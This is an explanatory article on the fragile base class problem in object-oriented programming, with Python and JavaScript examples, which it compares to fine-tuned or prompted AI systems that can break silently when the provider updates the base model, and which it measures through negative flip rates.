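# The fragile base class problem and fine-tuned AI models: do upstream model updates silently break what is built on them?

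## What does it mean to build on a base class or on a base AI model?

In object-oriented programming, the fragile base class problem is that a seemingly safe change to shared code can break other code that inherits from it. Many AI products now depend on a shared model in a similar way. For example, an insurer might adapt a general language model to sort claims, test the result and deploy it. Some months later, the developer of the general model replaces it with a better one. Does the claims sorter still behave as it did in the insurer's tests, and would anyone notice if it didn't?

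### Classes and inheritance

An object, in programming, is a bundle of data together with the operations that work on the data. Those operations are the object's methods. A class is the description from which a program makes objects of one kind. Payrolls are a favourite classroom case (the course notes in the University of Toronto's *Inheritance* have an `Employee` class with a `pay` method), and a small one in the language Python takes only a few lines:

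```python
class Employee:
    def pay(self):
        return 3000
    def payslip(self):
        return "Pay this month: " + str(self.pay())

class Salesperson(Employee):
    def pay(self):
        return 3000 + 500      # salary plus commission
```

The word in brackets on the `Salesperson` line makes `Employee` the base class and `Salesperson` its subclass. `Salesperson` has no `payslip` method of its own, so it inherits the one in `Employee`. When a program calls for a salesperson's payslip, Python looks in `Salesperson` first, then in `Employee`, where it finds the method and runs it. `Salesperson` does have its own `pay` method, so Python stops there and runs that version instead of the one in `Employee`. Programmers call this an override.

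The `payslip` method, defined in `Employee`, calls `self.pay()`. This is a self-call, a call that an object makes to one of its own methods. Here the object is a salesperson, so the overriding version of `pay` runs and the payslip shows 3500, although `Employee` has its own `pay` method that returns 3000. According to the Python tutorial, a base-class method that calls another method of the same class "may in fact end up calling a method of a derived class". This behaviour is also called open recursion. Hinze (2007), in *Closed and Open Recursion*, traces it to `self` being "late-bound", which means that the program determines which object `self` stands for, and so which method runs, only when the call happens.

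So the dependence runs in both directions. `Salesperson` needs `Employee` for its payslip, and `Employee`'s payslip code, whenever it runs for a salesperson, relies on a method that the author of `Employee` may never have seen. The subclass also contains only what differs from the base. Everything else comes from whatever `Employee` holds when the program runs. (In some languages objects inherit directly from other objects, either by a live link, called delegation, or by copying, called cloning.)

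### Base models, fine-tuning and prompts

A language model is in essence a very large formula that predicts what comes next in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights. A base model is a general language model on which developers build something more specialised.

The most thorough way to specialise a base model is full fine-tuning. The developer continues training it on examples of the narrower task, such as insurance claims labelled with the correct category, and lets every weight change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as changing the original weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. Each task therefore needs a complete new set of weights, which for GPT-3 took up about 350 gigabytes.

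Hu and colleagues proposed a much smaller addition, of the kind now known as an adapter. Inside a language model the text, by now converted into numbers, passes through a stack of layers, and much of the work in a layer is multiplication. A list of numbers x comes in, a matrix of weights W multiplies it, and Wx goes out. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, puts a second path beside the first, so that the layer's output h becomes

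**h = Wx + BAx**

(apart from a constant that scales the second term). Training keeps W frozen and changes only the two small matrices A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns and B has d rows and r columns, where r is a small number that the developer picks. The product BA has the same shape as W, so their outputs can be added.

The saving is large because r can be tiny. In GPT-3 the relevant width is 12,288, so a square matrix W of that size holds about 151 million weights. With r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304. However, BA can only represent corrections to W of rank r or lower. Hu and colleagues guessed that specialising a model for a task requires only such low-rank corrections, and on GPT-3 they found that an r of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried.

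Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted layer computes exactly what the base model's layer computes. Training then adjusts A and B so that the whole sum gives good answers on the task. The adapter is therefore a correction fitted to the outputs of one particular W, and has no use by itself. *BaLoRA* (2026) still uses this formula and starts with BA at zero.

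Because W never changes, developers can train any number of adapters separately and run them all on one copy of the base model. Hu and colleagues calculated that for GPT-3, with r = 4 and adapters on only two of the matrices in each layer's attention mechanism (the part that relates the words of a text to one another), an adapter took up about 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised models would then need roughly 354 gigabytes, including the base, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned ones. A server can keep the base in memory and swap adapters as requests arrive, so every user's system depends on the same W. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, describe this setup as a common way for one base model to serve many users.

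A developer who doesn't need to swap adapters can instead merge one into the base model by computing W + BA once and storing the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model runs as fast as the original, but merging makes it harder to handle requests for different tasks in one batch.

The lightest way to build on a base model is to write a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A prompt is the text a model receives with a request, and it can contain standing instructions, background documents and a few worked examples for the model to imitate. *Prompt engineering*, OpenAI's guide for developers, compares the developer's instructions to a function definition and the end user's messages to its arguments. The comparison is limited because a programming language fixes the meaning of a function definition, while the effect of a prompt depends on the model's current weights.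 The same guide cautions that even snapshots of models within one family can produce different results.

### Snapshots and aliases

Many developers use a model by sending requests over the internet to the company that runs it, without ever holding the weights themselves. Each request includes a model name. That name may be a snapshot, which is meant to always refer to the same weights, or an alias, which the company may point at a newer model.

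A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` was a snapshot and `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot with fixed weights, though a developer could reasonably mistake it for an alias. OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows the model that ChatGPT users currently get, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved it to a newer model on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. That makes it an alias by the definition above, but OpenAI calls it a snapshot in those entries.

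Even a true snapshot can change in behaviour. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a name fixed but may change the software around them, including the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word from the model's predictions. It acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. In a related case in September 2026, OpenAI repaired an image-encoding fault that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood pictures. The models' names stayed the same, and OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

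### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose that the insurer has 100 test claims with known right answers. The old system gets 80 right. After an update to the base model the new system gets 85 right, which looks like plain progress. Going through the claims one by one might give this:

| | New system right | New system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old system right** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Old system wrong** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
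| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The ten claims that the old system sorted correctly and the new one gets wrong are called negative flips, and the fifteen that changed from wrong to right are positive flips. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two, so it rose by five points even though a tenth of all the claims went from right to wrong.

The term comes from Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who studied updates to image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They define the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all test cases, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Other studies divide by the cases the old system got right, here 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, use the first denominator for language models. They also describe an older measure based on the second, backward trust compatibility, which is the share of formerly right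 cases that stay right, here 87.5%. The choice of denominator matters most when the old system was weak. If the old system had got only 40 claims right, the same ten flips would be 10% of all cases but 25% of the cases it got right. Comparing figures from different studies therefore requires checking which denominator each study used.

Some flipping happens even when the new model is no better than the old one. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training photographs and differed only in the random numbers they started from. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one with the other produces a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. Moving from AlexNet, an early classifier, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced about 3% negative flips. A flip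 rate of a few per cent therefore isn't in itself a sign of a bad update, although it still affects people like the one whose claim went to the wrong desk. It is more informative to compare that rate with the one that retraining an unchanged model would produce.

The measure ignores cases where both systems are wrong in different ways. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that these matter too, because people learn to cope with a system's usual mistakes. The measure also needs a clear right answer, which a summary of a conversation doesn't have. For such tasks, Echterhoff and colleagues score each output by its similarity to a reference text and count the cases in which the score falls.

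### Silent and loud breaks

Some upstream changes cause obvious errors. If someone deletes the `payslip` method from `Employee`, any program that calls for a salesperson's payslip stops with an error. The AI equivalent is the retirement of a model. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model then fail with an error code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its alias were retired on November 30, 2026, two months after the announcement. Such a failure can be expensive, especially for a team that missed the notice, but nobody keeps relying on the broken system without knowing it.

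In a silent break, the derived system keeps running without an error but no longer behaves as it did in testing. A payslip still prints, but with a wrong figure. The claims sorter still returns a permitted category, but the wrong one for some claims it used to sort correctly. An old adapter can fail in the same way. If an updated W has the same shape as the old one, the layer still computes Wx + BAx without an error, even though nobody trained or tested the adapter with the new W.

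Providers' promises leave room for silent breaks. In its *API Overview*, OpenAI commits to avoiding breaking changes to its programming interface and client libraries whenever it reasonably can, but tells developers to expect changes in prompting and model behaviour between snapshots. The format of requests and replies is therefore fairly safe, but their content can still change, and most ordinary error checks cover only the format. To catch a silent break, someone has to keep the old test cases, rerun them and compare the answers one at a time. An insurer that reran its hundred claims and checked only the total would see it rise from 80 to 85, and would probably approve the update.

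## How can a safe-looking change to a base class break the code that inherits from it?

An edit to the `Employee` class can cause a silent break. Suppose its author replaces the self-call in `payslip` with the number 3000. Every ordinary employee gets the same payslip as before, but a salesperson's drops from 3500 to 3000 because it no longer includes the commission. Few programmers would make that edit, since salaries change, but an edit that clearly improves the base class can cause the same kind of break. *A study of the fragile base class problem* (Mikhajlov and Sekerinski, 1998) opens with such a case.

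### A bag that stops counting

Their base class, `Bag`, is a collection that can hold the same item more than once. The subclass `CountingBag` keeps a running count, so that it can report its size without going through the items. In Python the pair looks roughly like this:

```python
class Bag:
    def __init__(self):
        self.items = []
    def add(self, item):
        self.items.append(item)
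    def addAll(self, new_items):
        for item in new_items:
            self.add(item)
    def size(self):
        return len(self.items)

class CountingBag(Bag):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.count = 0
    def add(self, item):
        self.count = self.count + 1
        super().add(item)
    def size(self):
        return self.count
```

The `__init__` method runs when a program creates the object, and `super()` gives access to the base class's version of a method. `CountingBag` overrides `add` and `size` but inherits `addAll`. Adding three items to an empty `CountingBag` and asking for its size sets off these calls:

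```
addAll(["pen", "cup", "key"])    Bag's version runs
    add("pen")                   CountingBag's version: count becomes 1
        add("pen")               Bag's version stores the pen
    add("cup")                   CountingBag's version: count becomes 2
        add("cup")               Bag's version stores the cup
    add("key")                   CountingBag's version: count becomes 3
        add("key")               Bag's version stores the key
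size()                           CountingBag's version returns 3
```

Now the author of `Bag` decides that `addAll` is slow, and rewrites it to store the whole list in one operation:

```python
    def addAll(self, new_items):
        self.items.extend(new_items)
```

A plain `Bag` behaves exactly as it did. It holds three items and its size is 3. For a `CountingBag` the calls are now:

```
addAll(["pen", "cup", "key"])    Bag's version stores all three items
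size()                           CountingBag's version returns 0
```

The three items are in the bag, but nothing called `add`, so the count did not change. No error appears, and nobody has edited `CountingBag`.

It's hard to say who made the mistake. The developer of `Bag` could have run all its tests and seen them pass, and the developer of `CountingBag` took a sensible shortcut. Mens, Steyaert and Lucas (1996), in *Documenting Evolving Software Systems through Reuse Contracts*, give the same example with a class `Set` and a subclass `CountableSet`, and point out that a developer who knows that `addAll` depends on `add` needs to override only `add`. Mikhajlov and Sekerinski associate the problem with open systems, where the people who maintain the base class don't know what others have built on it. The fault is then hard to track down, as Walter (2011) remarks in *With Great Powers*, because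 its cause is in one organisation's code and its effect is in another's.

A more cautious subclass author might override `addAll` too, so that it adds the length of the list to the count and then calls the base class's `addAll`. This gives 3 with the revised `Bag` but 6 with the original, where each item also passes through the overriding `add` and is counted twice. Each of these two subclasses is right for only one version of `Bag`. *Effective Java* discusses a nearly identical subclass of Java's `HashSet` in the chapter "Favor Composition Over Inheritance", and calls the base class's use of its own methods an implementation detail, "subject to change from release to release". The chapter's slightly better version overrides `addAll` with a loop that calls `add` once per item. This is correct however the base class implements `addAll`, but only because the subclass no longer uses the inherited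 method.

### The flexibility property

Mikhajlov and Sekerinski turned the hope that a revision is harmless into a property that one can prove or refute. It rests on the idea of refinement. A class C′ refines a class C, written C ⊑ C′, if a program that expects C objects can receive C′ objects instead and never observe anything that C doesn't allow. They also separate a subclass into the base class C and a modifier M, which is everything the subclass adds or overrides, and write the complete subclass as (M mod C). The flexibility property is then

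**if C ⊑ C′ and C ⊑ (M mod C), then C ⊑ (M mod C′)**

Suppose the revised base class and the original subclass can each stand in for the old base class. Then applying the same modifier to the revised base class should still produce a class that can stand in for the old base class.

If C is the original `Bag`, C′ is the revised one and M is the extra lines in `CountingBag`, both conditions hold but the conclusion is false. After three additions, the new combination returns a size of 0, which no `Bag` would do.

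The flexibility property is weaker than a user of the subclass might want, because it compares the new subclass with the old base class, not the old subclass. Suppose `CountingBag` had left `size` alone and reported its count through a new method, `additions`. After the revision, `additions` would return 0, and programs that relied on it would break. The flexibility property would still hold, because `Bag` has no `additions` method to compare against. A proof of flexibility therefore protects only the behaviour that a subclass shares with its base, but people usually write a subclass, or fine-tune a model, to get behaviour that the base doesn't have.

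### Five ways to fail, and one more

Mikhajlov and Sekerinski give five small examples in which the property fails, each for a different reason.

One such failure is called unanticipated mutual recursion. A base class has two methods, m and n, and each adds 1 to a number x. A subclass overrides n to call m, which works. Then the base class's author notices the duplicated line and rewrites m to call n. On a base object, m still adds 1, but on a subclass object, m calls the overriding n, which calls m again, and so on until the program runs out of memory and crashes. The crash at least makes this failure easy to notice.

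A revision can also break a subclass by relying on behavior that the base class's description doesn't guarantee. In one example, the base class computes square roots and fourth roots, and its description requires only that raising the result to the second or fourth power gives back the input. This makes −4 as valid a square root of 16 as 4, so a subclass follows the description when it overrides the square-root method to always return the negative root. The revised base class computes a fourth root by taking the square root twice, which works with the base class's own square-root method because that method returns positive roots. In the subclass, the first call turns 16 into −4, and the second fails because −4 has no real square root.

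The unjustified assumption can also be in the subclass. Suppose `Salesperson` adds a method that calculates tax from the figure on the inherited payslip. The tax is right only if that figure includes the commission, which it does only because `payslip` happens to call `pay`. Replacing that call with the number 3000 in the base class breaks the tax calculation as well.

A subclass can also break if it reads or changes the base class's data directly. Suppose a subclass adds items straight to the `items` list, and a revised `Bag` starts to keep its size in a separate variable that `add` and `addAll` update. `Bag`'s own methods keep the list and the variable consistent, but the subclass changes only the list, so the reported size is now too low.

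In the remaining example, the subclass has its own data that must agree with the base class's data. Mikhajlov and Sekerinski call this agreement a binding invariant. `CountingBag` fits this description because its `count` is useful only while it equals the number of items in the list. With the original `Bag`, the two were always equal because every item went through `add`. But the equality appears nowhere in `Bag`, and its author had no reason to preserve it.

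Even just adding a method to a base class can break its subclasses. Ruby and Leavens (2000), in *Safely Creating Correct Subclasses without Seeing Superclass Code*, describe method capture, in which a new version of the base class gains a method whose name a subclass already uses for something else. For example, a `Salesperson` subclass of `Employee` may already have a `bonus` method that returns a yearly total. If `Employee` gains its own `bonus` method and `payslip` starts to call it, a salesperson's monthly payslip will show the yearly total. Some languages catch this. Scala requires the word `override` on every method that replaces an inherited one, so recompiling the old subclass gives an error. Python would run the code and produce the wrong payslip.

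### When a revision is provably safe

Mikhajlov and Sekerinski also prove a positive result. If everyone keeps to certain restrictions, the flexibility property holds and a revised base class can replace the old one under any subclass. In plain terms the restrictions are these:

- The revision and the subclass must not together create a new cycle of methods that call one another.
- A revised method may rely on the class's other methods only for what the original base class promises.
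- The author of a subclass must reason about inherited methods as though the base class's self-calls ran the base class's own versions.
- A subclass may reach the base class's data only by calling methods.

According to Ruby and Leavens, the theorem also does not cover subclasses that declare new variables. `CountingBag` therefore falls outside the proof for two reasons. It declares a variable, `count`, and that count is correct only if the self-call in `addAll` reaches the overriding `add`. A programmer who followed the third rule would have concluded that `addAll` does not update the count, and would have overridden `addAll` from the start.

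These restrictions are sufficient for safety, but the theorem doesn't show that they are necessary. Plenty of subclasses that violate them will keep working after most revisions. The ban on new variables also rules out a large share of the subclasses that people write in practice. Mikhajlov and Sekerinski still seem to have had working programmers in mind, because their earlier technical report, *The Fragile Base Class Problem and Its Solution* (1997), includes three checklists for applying the results informally, one each for system designers, developers and extenders.

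Ruby and Leavens relax the rules by letting subclasses have variables and override methods that take part in a cycle of calls, but the base class must come with a "subclassing contract" that lists the methods each method calls and the variables it accesses. They planned a tool that would generate this list from the code and warn when a new version makes calls or accesses that the old version did not. The revised `addAll` would trigger a warning because it writes to `items` itself, which previously only `add` did.

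All of this assumes a specification, a statement of what the base class must do, as distinct from what its code happens to do. Both conditions in the flexibility property are comparisons with C, so somebody has to say what C allows. Mikhajlov and Sekerinski work in the refinement calculus, a mathematical method for proving that one program can replace another. There, a class can contain a line such as "some r with r² = x" instead of a procedure for finding r. That line allows r to be negative. Without it, one could equally well say that the subclass was wrong to return negative roots.

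Most real base classes have no specification that exact. Ruby and Leavens observe that programmers usually have to study the base class's source code before they can write a subclass, because the documentation isn't enough. They then learn everything the code does, including by accident, and can't tell which behaviour its author means to keep. The problem is worse for base models. OpenAI's compatibility promise, for example, doesn't cover model behaviour, so nobody could prove that new weights refine the old ones, because no required behaviour is stated.

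*Detecting unanticipated mutual recursion using Elegant Objects representation of object-oriented programs* (Kudasov, Olokin and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to look for fragile classes without a specification or a second version of the code. The method generates plausible revisions by inlining, which means replacing a call to a method with the body of that method. Programmers often inline code when they tidy up, and it shouldn't change what the class itself does. The paper calls a base class evidently fragile in a program if some inlined version of it would change the behaviour of a subclass in that program.

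In their example, method f of a base class returns 3 and method g returns whatever f returns. A subclass overrides f to return whatever g returns, so calling f on a subclass object loops forever. If the base class inlines f, so that g returns 3 directly, the same call returns 3. `Bag` is evidently fragile by this definition too, since inlining `add` inside `addAll` stops the count. However, Kudasov and colleagues' detection algorithm covers only mutual recursion. That is still more than Walter expected in 2011, when he doubted that tools could find this kind of fragility automatically.

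### The binary form of the problem

Programmers also use the name "fragile base class problem" for a fault unrelated to self-calls. In languages such as C++, a compiler translates the program into machine code before it runs, replacing the name of each variable in an object with its distance from the start of the object in memory. Suppose an `Employee` object holds only a salary, in bytes 0 to 7. A `Salesperson` object holds the salary in the same place and a commission in bytes 8 to 15, so the compiled `Salesperson` code uses the number 8 to find the commission.

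Now the author of `Employee` adds an allowance, which takes up bytes 8 to 15, and ships a new compiled library. The old `Salesperson` code still reads and writes the commission at byte 8, where the new `Employee` code keeps the allowance, so each value overwrites the other. The program may crash or produce a strange number, yet the source code contains no error for the author of `Salesperson` to find. Recompiling `Salesperson` moves the commission to byte 16 and fixes the fault.

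C2 Wiki's *Fragile Base Class Problem* calls this the syntactic form and the `CountingBag` kind the semantic form. Language designers have largely solved the syntactic form. C2 Wiki's *Fragile Binary Interface Problem* explains that Java and C# find an object's members by name or similar means rather than at a fixed distance. This can be slower, although compiling while the program runs can recover the lost speed. The semantic form occurs in any language with overriding and self-calls. The count would still be 0 after recompiling `CountingBag` against the revised `Bag`.

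### What the remedies cost

The mildest remedy is to make the base class's data private, so that only its own methods can access it. This prevents the direct-access failure, but it doesn't fix `CountingBag`, which never accessed `items`. It also makes it harder to write a subclass that doesn't depend on how the base class's methods work, because Effective Java notes that some methods can't be rewritten in a subclass without access to the private data.

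A base class's author can also forbid overriding. Java has the keyword `final` for this, and Kotlin forbids overriding unless the author explicitly allows it. Kudasov and colleagues report that Joshua Bloch, who wrote *Effective Java*, recommends that library designers close whole classes to inheritance this way. A closed class has no subclasses to break, but this also means that nobody can write `CountingBag` as a subclass.

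A less restrictive version lets subclasses override the public methods but stops those methods from calling each other. In Northeastern University's *Lecture 11*, a class for sets of integers puts the code that stores an item in a private method that subclasses can't override, and both `add` and `addAll` call it. This should work because, as Monmouth University's *Implementing Subtype Polymorphism* (2004) explains, the problem almost always arises when a call that the base class makes internally runs a subclass's method instead of its own.

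Applied to `Bag`, this makes the failure appear at the start, because a `CountingBag` that overrides only `add` would miss everything added through `addAll`. Its author would see a count of 0 in the first test and override `addAll` too. Later changes to which methods `Bag` calls internally would then not break the subclass. The drawback is that the author has to override both methods instead of one. Some classes, such as `Employee` with its payslip, are also designed around the internal call.

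*Selective Open Recursion* (Aldrich, 2004) proposes letting the base class's developer make that choice for each method. A self-call would run the class's own version unless the developer had marked the method as open, in which case it would run any overriding version. Calls from outside the object would still run the overriding version. The developer of `Employee` would mark `pay` as open, and the developer of `Bag` would probably leave `add` unmarked. Subclass developers could then see from the marks which internal calls they may rely on. But the base class's developer has to guess in advance which calls they will need, and must keep making those calls in every later version. Python and Java treat self-calls to ordinary overridable methods as open, so changing the default in those languages would change the meaning of existing programs.

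The most common advice is to avoid inheriting code at all. Walter retells a story about James Gosling, the inventor of Java, who said that if he could do the language over again he would "leave out classes", by which he meant this kind of inheritance. The usual substitute is composition, in which the new object contains an object of the old class and passes requests on to it:

```python
class CountingBag:
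    def __init__(self):
        self.bag = Bag()
        self.count = 0
    def add(self, item):
        self.count = self.count + 1
        self.bag.add(item)
    def addAll(self, new_items):
        self.count = self.count + len(new_items)
        self.bag.addAll(new_items)
    def size(self):
        return self.count
```

When this `addAll` runs, it adds three to the count and passes the list to the inner `Bag`. If the inner `Bag` has the original `addAll`, its self-calls go to its own `add`, since the object making them is a plain `Bag`. The revised `addAll` makes no self-calls, so the count is 3 with either version.

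Composition costs some typing, because the author must write a forwarding method for every operation that the new class should offer, and must write another whenever `Bag` gains one. It also gives up the useful self-calls along with the dangerous ones. An `Employee` wrapped inside a `Salesperson` would print 3000 on the payslip. Ruby and Leavens add that the wrapper can't use methods that the base class reserves for its subclasses, and they cite an example by Clemens Szyperski, an author on component software, of inheritance that composition can't reproduce at all. (Some languages build new objects out of existing ones as a matter of course, and their version of the problem is somewhat different.)

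### Checking a revision against its dependents

The remedies so far limit what people can write. In *Reuse Contracts*, Steyaert, Lucas and colleagues (1996) instead tried to make the effects of a revision predictable. People can always avoid a bad revision by staying with the old version, but they point out that this leaves different systems using many versions of the same component, and its users miss the improvements.

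A reuse contract is a short description of a class that lists its important methods and, for each one, the other methods it calls. The contract for the `Set` class of Mens and colleagues records that `addAll` calls `add`. Contracts for subclasses and revisions use a small fixed vocabulary to state how they differ from the original. A class can extend the original with new methods, refine existing methods by adding calls to their lists, or concretise a method that the original left without code. Each of these operations has an inverse. Coarsening, the inverse of refining, removes calls from the list.

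The counting subclass, `CountableSet`, concretises `add`. The faster version, `OptimisedSet`, coarsens the original because its `addAll` no longer calls `add`. The two contracts conflict because the subclass supplies its own version of a method that the revision has stopped calling. A tool can find this conflict with a simple rule, without reading the code or running a test. It also names the methods involved, so the subclass's author knows where to look. Mens and colleagues had prototypes of such a tool and of another that drafted contracts from existing Smalltalk code.

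The method has gaps. Somebody has to decide which calls are important enough to record, and Ruby and Leavens complain that there are no guidelines for doing so. A contract also lists only which methods call which. The fourth-root revision would show up as a new call to the square-root method, but if a later version made `pay` return a yearly figure instead of a monthly one, the lists of calls would stay the same and the contracts would show no conflict. The check also requires contracts for the subclasses, which in an open system belong to people the base class's author doesn't know. Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Reuse Contracts homepage* was last revised in February 2001 and is no longer maintained.

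### How often does it happen?

The examples prove that a safe-looking change can break a subclass, but not that this happens often. In *Fragile base-class problem, problem?*, Sabané, Guéhéneuc and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how common the problem is, apparently for the first time. They took several versions of seven open-source systems that together used 58 frameworks (large libraries that programmers extend, often by subclassing). They then searched the resulting 301 combinations for arrangements of classes that could lead to two aspects of the problem.

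Sabané and colleagues found 112,263 of these arrangements, or about 373 per combination. The subclasses in them needed no more edits and contained no more faults than other classes, which suggests that the problem is not serious in practice. The researchers then asked 41 participants to examine 104 bugs from three open-source systems, and the participants judged that none was related to the fragile base class problem.

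This is good evidence that the risky arrangements are mostly harmless. An arrangement does damage only if the framework's author later makes the wrong kind of change, and perhaps authors seldom do. They may know which of their methods people override and hear quickly from users when an update goes wrong. The count of 112,263 is also less informative than it seems, since the same code can presumably be counted more than once if it appears in several versions of one system.

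But the study doesn't settle the question. It covers two aspects of the problem, while Mikhajlov and Sekerinski illustrated five. Finding no cases among 104 bugs also doesn't rule out a low rate. Even if the 104 were a random sample of all bugs, the true share could be almost 3% and a sample of that size would still contain no cases about one time in twenty. More important for silent breaks, a study like this includes only bugs that somebody has noticed and reported. If a revised framework made a count slightly too low in a program whose users never check the count, there would be no bug report to review.

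## What changes when objects inherit directly from other objects?

The count in `CountingBag` failed because the base class stopped calling a method that the subclass had overridden. The same thing can happen in a language without classes. In a prototype-based language, programmers make one working object, the prototype, and derive other objects directly from it. JavaScript is by far the most widely used language of this kind. Some of its advocates say that prototypes avoid the problems of class inheritance. Whether they do depends mostly on whether the new object keeps a link to the prototype or receives a copy of it.

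### Elephants, turtles and points

*Using Prototypical Objects to Implement Shared Behavior in Object Oriented Systems* (Lieberman, 1986) introduces the idea with two elephants, Clyde and Fred. With classes, a programmer first describes the set of all elephants and then creates Clyde and Fred as members of it. With prototypes, Clyde comes first. Fred's record links to Clyde and stores whatever is different about Fred. To find out how many legs Fred has, the program checks Fred's record and, if it finds nothing there, uses Clyde's four. If Fred has three legs, the programmer stores that in Fred's record, where the program will find it first. Lieberman thought this was closer to how people learn, since they seem to be better at generalising from examples than at starting from abstract principles.

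Objects inherit directly from other objects through delegation. When an object has no method for a request, it passes the request to its prototype, along with a reference to the object that first received it. Any self-calls in the prototype's method then go to that first object. Lieberman illustrates this with "turtles", objects that move across a screen and draw a line behind them. A turtle's `back` method calls `forward` with a negative distance. A programmer can derive a turtle that draws dashed lines by overriding only `forward`. When the dashed turtle is told to go back, the prototype's `back` runs and calls the dashed turtle's `forward`, so the line is dashed. If the dashed turtle had passed on the request without the reference, as a wrapper does in composition, the original turtle would have called its own `forward` and drawn a solid line.

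Delegation therefore keeps both the useful self-calls that composition gives up and the risk that comes with them. If someone rewrites the original turtle's `back` to draw its line directly, the original turtle draws as before, but the dashed turtle now leaves a solid line whenever it goes back.

The language Self took these ideas furthest by having no classes at all. In *SELF*, a revision of their 1987 paper, Ungar and Smith (1991) explain that a program makes a new point on a plane by copying an existing one. The copy has its own x and y coordinates and a pointer to the same parent object as the original. Copying a point doesn't copy the methods that all points share, such as addition. These exist only in the parent, so one edit to the parent changes every point. Ungar and Smith chose this deliberately, objecting that a system in which each object carries all its own behaviour would give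 up "the ability to make sweeping changes by changing shared behavior".

Self also has far more self-calls than most languages. Even reading a coordinate is a message that the object sends to itself, which is where the language got its name. Ungar and Smith illustrate the convenience with a point whose x is a new random number each time it is read. This point can reuse all the existing code for points, because that code reads x through a self-call. But suppose a shared method computes x squared by reading x twice, and its author changes it to read x once and reuse the value. Ordinary points still give the same result, but the random point, which used to return the product of two different numbers, now returns a true square. That may be an improvement, but the method's author had no way of knowing it would happen.

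### Link or copy

The distinction between classes and prototypes turns out to matter less here than it might seem. In *On the Notion of Inheritance* (Taivalsaari, 1996), the starting point is that computer memory offers only two direct ways to relate one thing to another: a reference from one to the other, or placing them side by side. Inheritance can accordingly work by delegation, where the new object refers to its parent, or by cloning, where it contains a copy of what the parent had. (Taivalsaari's word for cloning is concatenation.) Either method can serve either kind of language:

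| | Delegation (a link) | Cloning (a copy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Classes** | Smalltalk | Simula, Beta |
| **Prototypes** | Self, JavaScript | Kevo, Omega |

Teachers sometimes merge the two distinctions. Simpson's *Classical vs Prototypal Inheritance*, for example, presents class inheritance as copying and prototype inheritance as linking. This describes JavaScript well, but not Smalltalk, where the search for a method missing from a class continues in its superclass, much as Self continues the search in a parent object. Python also uses a live link, so a running program can replace a method in a base class.

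JavaScript inherited its prototypes from Self, as Smashing Magazine's *How Marketing Changed OOP In JavaScript* (2023) recounts, and its built-in form of inheritance is delegation. But it also has a simple command for copying an object's properties, so the two can stand side by side in one program. In JavaScript, `this` does the job that `self` does in Python:

```javascript
const employee = {
  pay() { return 3000; },
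  yearlyPay() { return 11 * this.pay(); }     // a mistake: should be 12
};

const linked = Object.create(employee);       // delegation
linked.pay = function () { return 3500; };

const copied = Object.assign({}, employee);   // cloning
copied.pay = function () { return 3500; };

// Later, while the program is running, someone repairs the mistake:
employee.yearlyPay = function () { return 12 * this.pay(); };

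// Later still, someone simplifies the method:
employee.yearlyPay = function () { return 12 * 3000; };
```

`Object.create` makes an empty object with a link to `employee`. `Object.assign` copies the properties of `employee` into a new object, which has no link to `employee` afterwards. Both new objects then get their own `pay` method, which includes a commission. Calling `yearlyPay` on each object at three moments gives these results:

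| | `employee` | `linked` | `copied` |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 33,000 | 38,500 | 38,500 |
| **After the repair** | 36,000 | 42,000 | 38,500 |
| **After the simplification** | 36,000 | 36,000 | 38,500 |

At the start, `linked` has no `yearlyPay` of its own, so JavaScript follows the link and runs the method in `employee`. The self-call finds the overriding `pay`, so the result is 11 times 3500, or 38,500. `copied` gets the same figure from its own copy of the method. After the repair, the next call to `linked` returns the correct 42,000. The simplification also takes effect at the next call, and the commission disappears. Anyone testing only `employee` would see 36,000 before and after the simplification and conclude that nothing had changed. `copied` still includes the commission, but it will go on mistakenly multiplying by 11 until somebody edits it.

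So delegation keeps the fragile base class problem and lets it strike a program that is already running. In a language such as Java, a revised base class normally arrives when someone rebuilds or restarts the program, which at least offers an occasion for testing. Here one call returned 42,000 and the next could return 36,000. Cloning removes the problem, at the price of all later repairs. (Whether a fine-tuned model holds a link to its base model or a copy of it matters in much the same way.)

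With delegation, a change to an object immediately affects the objects that inherit from it, and early advocates regarded this as an advantage. Lieberman complained that in Flavors, a class-based system for Lisp, adding one method to the root class forced the system to recompile every class, which effectively stopped people from modifying anything near the top of the hierarchy.

Cloning has a milder version of the same difficulty. *Simplifying JavaScript with Concatenation-Based Prototype Inheritance* (Taivalsaari, 2009) proposed making it easier to inherit by copying in JavaScript, and listed the inability to change many objects at once among the drawbacks. To add a method to a group of copies, a programmer has to loop through them. Taivalsaari's own language, Kevo, had kept track of families of clones so that a change to one object could spread to the others when necessary, but the rules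 for this turned out to be rather complex in practice. A copy that receives later changes automatically is also exposed to bad ones again, unless someone checks each change first.

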